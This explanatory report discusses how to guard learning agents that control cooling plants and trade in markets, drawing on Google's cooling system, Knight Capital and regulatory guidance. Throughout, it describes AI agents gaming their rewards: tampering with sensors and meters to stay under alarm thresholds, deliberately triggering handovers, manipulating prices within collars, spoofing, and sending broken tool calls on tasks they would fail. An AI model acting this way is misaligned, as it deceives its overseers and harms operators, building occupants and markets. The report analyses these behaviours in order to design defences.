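If the situations arise by accident ten times a year, a miss rate of one in ten and a failure rate of one in 100 mean that the plant suffers damage about once a century. But if slow pumps raise the reward, the agent may try slowing them every day, and the same rates then give damage about once every three years. Damage could be even more frequent, because training reinforces whatever gets past the local controller.

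The operator should count how often the safety device acts, and investigate if the number rises. Penalizing the agent for each shutdown would discourage it from causing shutdowns, but would also reward it for disabling the device, so the agent must be unable to tamper with the device.

### Google's eight mechanisms

Google's 2016 data-centre system only made recommendations, and the operators found them too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, chose settings in much the same way as the agent in the later DeepMind–Trane trials, and sent them to the site.

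Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. They don't separate protection against error from protection against gaming, but the two differ a good deal.

| Mechanism | Protection against error | Protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Discard actions with uncertain results | Avoids unfamiliar settings | Blocks new tricks until the networks can predict them |
| Check actions in the cloud and again on site | Catches a fault in one of the checks | Blocks forbidden actions whatever they earn |
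| Monitor the limits continuously | Catches violations early | Works only if the readings are true |
| Switch to a neutral state after a violation | Contains the damage | Works only if the readings are true |
| Make the switch smoothly | Prevents sudden changes | None |
| Keep the cloud and the site in constant contact | Reveals a lost connection | None |
| Keep the old rules as a backup | Keeps the cooling running | Ends the agent's control once someone notices |
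| Let operators take over at any time | Deals with unforeseen faults | Ends the agent's control once someone notices |

Discarding actions with uncertain effects gives less protection against a trick the longer it has worked. If opening a valve reliably makes a thermometer read low, the data are consistent, so the networks soon predict the effect with confidence and the rule no longer stops the agent from opening it.

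The double check is the best protection against gaming, because it doesn't depend on the reward or on anyone noticing a problem. The operators write one list of constraints for the program in the cloud, and the local control system applies its own. If neither allows the agent to touch the bypass valve, the agent can't open it. But two lists written by the same people may leave out the same things. The chiller agent in the DeepMind–Trane trials also filtered its actions, but its building managers had never written down all their rules.

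Returning control to the old rules can give an agent a reason to break a limit deliberately. If the hours after a handover are left out of its score, an agent that expects a hot, expensive afternoon could gain by breaking a minor limit in the morning, much as Cursor's Composer learned to send broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The operator can prevent this by counting the hours after a handover against the agent. Gamble and Gao don't say how Google scored those hours.

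Limits also reduce what the agent can achieve. Google deliberately kept the agent within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even so, savings grew from 12% when the agent took control to about 30% nine months later, compared with the data centres' own past performance. A good record is a natural reason to widen the limits, but it provides little evidence of how the agent will behave with settings it has never been able to use.

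Google measured those savings in electricity used per unit of cooling, and tampering can distort both quantities. When the agent at the hypothetical plant opened the bypass valve, the chillers used slightly less electricity and the readings overstated the heat removed. The ratio would appear to improve by 30%, although the true improvement was 7% and the building was getting water that was too warm. Nothing suggests that this happened at Google, but someone monitoring the ratio would think such an agent was succeeding.

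### Guidance for AI in working plants

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computer systems, including building management systems, that monitor and control physical equipment.

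Much of the advice resembles Google's design. The agencies advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they switch it off, and to make sure they can return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also advise limiting AI's direct control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does have direct control, they suggest using thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to bring in a person.

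The guidance is stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An operator who lets a language model choose water temperatures should therefore keep the safety cut-outs separate from it. The guidance places language models mainly in business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant.

It also prefers systems that push data out of the plant's network without leaving a permanent way in. A program that only gives advice can work this way, but a cloud controller like Google's has to send commands back every five minutes, and an agent or an intruder might use that connection to reach other equipment. Running the controller on site would avoid the connection, though the operator would still have to keep the controller away from the instruments.

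Human override becomes less effective if operators stop practising manual control. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it, and recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses. For example, an engineer can feel whether a supply pipe is warm, which gives evidence that an agent can't change by editing a database.

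The guidance lists risks such as cyberattacks, poor data and models that become less accurate over time, but not a controller that learns to exploit a faulty sensor. Several of its measures would still help, particularly the alternative sensors, but an operator who followed the list might never look for the problem. The guidance is also voluntary, and it notes that current international standards for AI are mostly written for office computing.

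### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known argument for hard trading limits comes from a trading program that did not learn. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) how the firm lost more than \$460 million in one morning.

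Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

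In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, that server began running Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

The server had received 212 customer orders, but in about 45 minutes it sent millions of orders to the market, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about \$3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing \$3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost about \$10 million per minute of trading. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in \$12-million SEC fine* (2013).

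Knight had a \$2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, and at the average rate the account would have passed it in about a second. But the limit wasn't connected to the router, so the orders continued. The firm's main risk screen depended on someone watching it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had a cap on prices, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had.

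Knight's staff didn't help much either. Knight's computers had sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight should have had a control just before orders left for the market, such as a comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control can stop excess orders without identifying their cause, so it would also stop a learning agent that kept buying shares to raise its own paper profit. Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

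### What the trading rules require

The US market access rule already applied to Knight in 2012. It requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset financial limit. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders with unreasonable prices or sizes. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Because of a drafting error, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

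The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to use price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and to cap the size and value of each order and the number of messages sent to an exchange. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders.

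Some of the rules require independent checks. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader must monitor it. Before a firm sends an order that its own controls have blocked, the risk team must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. Firms must also compare their trading records with those of exchanges and brokers, which would expose an agent that inflated its profit by editing the firm's records.

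Warnings of disorderly trading must arrive within five seconds, whereas alerts about possible manipulation can wait until the next trading day. The delay is understandable because manipulation is harder to recognise, but an agent that retrains every night may have learned from a manipulative trade before anyone sees the alert. A firm could avoid this by withholding each day's trades from training until its surveillance team has reviewed them.

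Retraining is also difficult because EU rules require firms to test an algorithm again after any material change. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) warned in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. If each night's training raises an agent's average order by 0.5%, no single update looks important, but after 250 trading days the orders are about 3.5 times as large. Firms would see this growth if they compared each version with the last one that passed a full test, rather than with the previous day's. The briefing, which is not binding, suggests retesting after retraining.

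### Regulators on learning agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors, firms or markets. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do, where to involve people, and how to restrict agents' actions. These are only suggestions, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA's members most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, so the warning was mostly about future uses.

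The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that a trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. It might also collude or manipulate prices without its managers intending or noticing it. The Bank was describing possibilities, since autonomous trading models didn't appear to be in widespread use. In its latest survey, financial firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous.

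Limits on each firm don't fully prevent large price moves caused by many agents selling at once. Suppose ten agents at different firms learn to sell in response to the same signal, and each sells 100 units of an asset priced at \$100. If every unit sold lowers the price by one cent, each agent moves the price by only 1%, well within a 5% collar, but together they move it by 10%. If each firm's collar follows the latest market price, it will keep allowing sales as the price falls.

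The Bank's later statements are more urgent. Its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026, said that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In June, in *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026) raised the idea of a kill switch to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public goals such as stability. This would be a version of charging an agent for harm, and the charge would be hard to calculate because nobody can observe how stable the market would have been without that agent.

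A market-wide switch needs a centralised market. At the same conference, the economist Tobias Adrian (2026) cautioned that kill switches and circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price movements, may work less well in private or fragmented markets. AI could bring fast, automated trading to those markets.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record one member's suggestion that agents that drive the behaviour of many customers may also need kill switches. An agent could do serious damage without trading shares if, for example, it moved many people's savings out of one bank at the same time.

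### Stopping a plant and stopping a trader

People have much more time to intervene in a cooling plant than in a market. In the 45 minutes it took Knight to build up its losses, an agent that acts every five minutes would make nine decisions, so it is practical to ask an engineer to approve the unusual ones. In finance, Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes, so more of the protection has to be automatic.

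The two fields also differ in what happens after a shutdown. An office building can usually do without cooling for an hour, and an overheated room will cool down again, though damage such as a burst chiller tube is permanent until repaired. A data centre can't switch its cooling off, because the servers would overheat. Its safe state is a simpler controller that keeps the cooling running, which is why Google kept the old rules ready.

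A trading firm has no equally simple safe state. A kill switch cancels unfilled orders but leaves completed trades in place. To reverse them, the firm has to trade again, and the price moves against it. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

An agent would find it much harder to alter trading records than a plant's meter readings. Exchanges and brokers keep their own records of trades, while a plant's operator owns nearly all of its meters and the agent works on the same network. But a trading agent can change the price itself by trading, so it can still manipulate its reward even if the records are secure.

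### Gaming within the limits

A limit wide enough for normal work usually leaves room for some manipulation. In the earlier benchmark example, an agent with contracts on 1,000 units could earn \$5,000 by pushing the price from \$100 to \$110. The table shows how much of that gain remains if a collar limits how far the agent can push the price.

| Largest price movement allowed | Units bought | Net gain |
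|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | \$5,000 |
| 9.5% | 950 | \$4,988 |
| 1% | 100 | \$950 |
| 0.1% | 10 | \$99.50 |

A 9.5% collar, the percentage Knight used for its price cap, removes almost none of the agent's gain. Even with a 1% collar, an agent that repeated the trade every day would earn nearly \$240,000 a year. A 0.1% collar removes most of the gain, but it would also block a great deal of honest trading. Caps on messages have the same weakness, because an agent that has learned to spoof may need only a few orders at a time.

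Suppose an alarm sounds when the cooling plant operator's electricity meter and the utility's meter differ by more than 3%. An agent that makes the operator's meter read 2.9% low would add about 290 kWh a day to its computed saving without setting off the alarm. That is almost a third of the 900 kWh that honest control could save at most.

An agent may also use up a safety margin that nobody wrote down. The old controller supplied water at 5.5°C, although the limit was 7°C. If the thermometer had been reading 1°C too low, the real temperature would have been 6.5°C, which is still acceptable. An agent that saves energy by running at the limit would supply water at 8°C under the same fault. Lowering the limit by the thermometer's largest likely error would prevent this but reduce the savings.

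Neither limit would stop the agent from shifting work to the fans that the plant's meter leaves out, because doing so breaks no rule.

Where a cap on size would still allow too much manipulation, the operator can sometimes remove something the manipulation depends on. If the agent can't hold contracts tied to the benchmark, buying 100 units to push up the price costs it \$50 and earns nothing. If it can't control the bypass valve, it can't use the valve to distort the thermometer reading. Both restrictions can interfere with legitimate work, since traders use such contracts to reduce risk and engineers may need the valve for maintenance. The operator can leave decisions about the contracts and the valve to a person or a separate system whose pay or reward doesn't depend on the benchmark or the thermometer reading.
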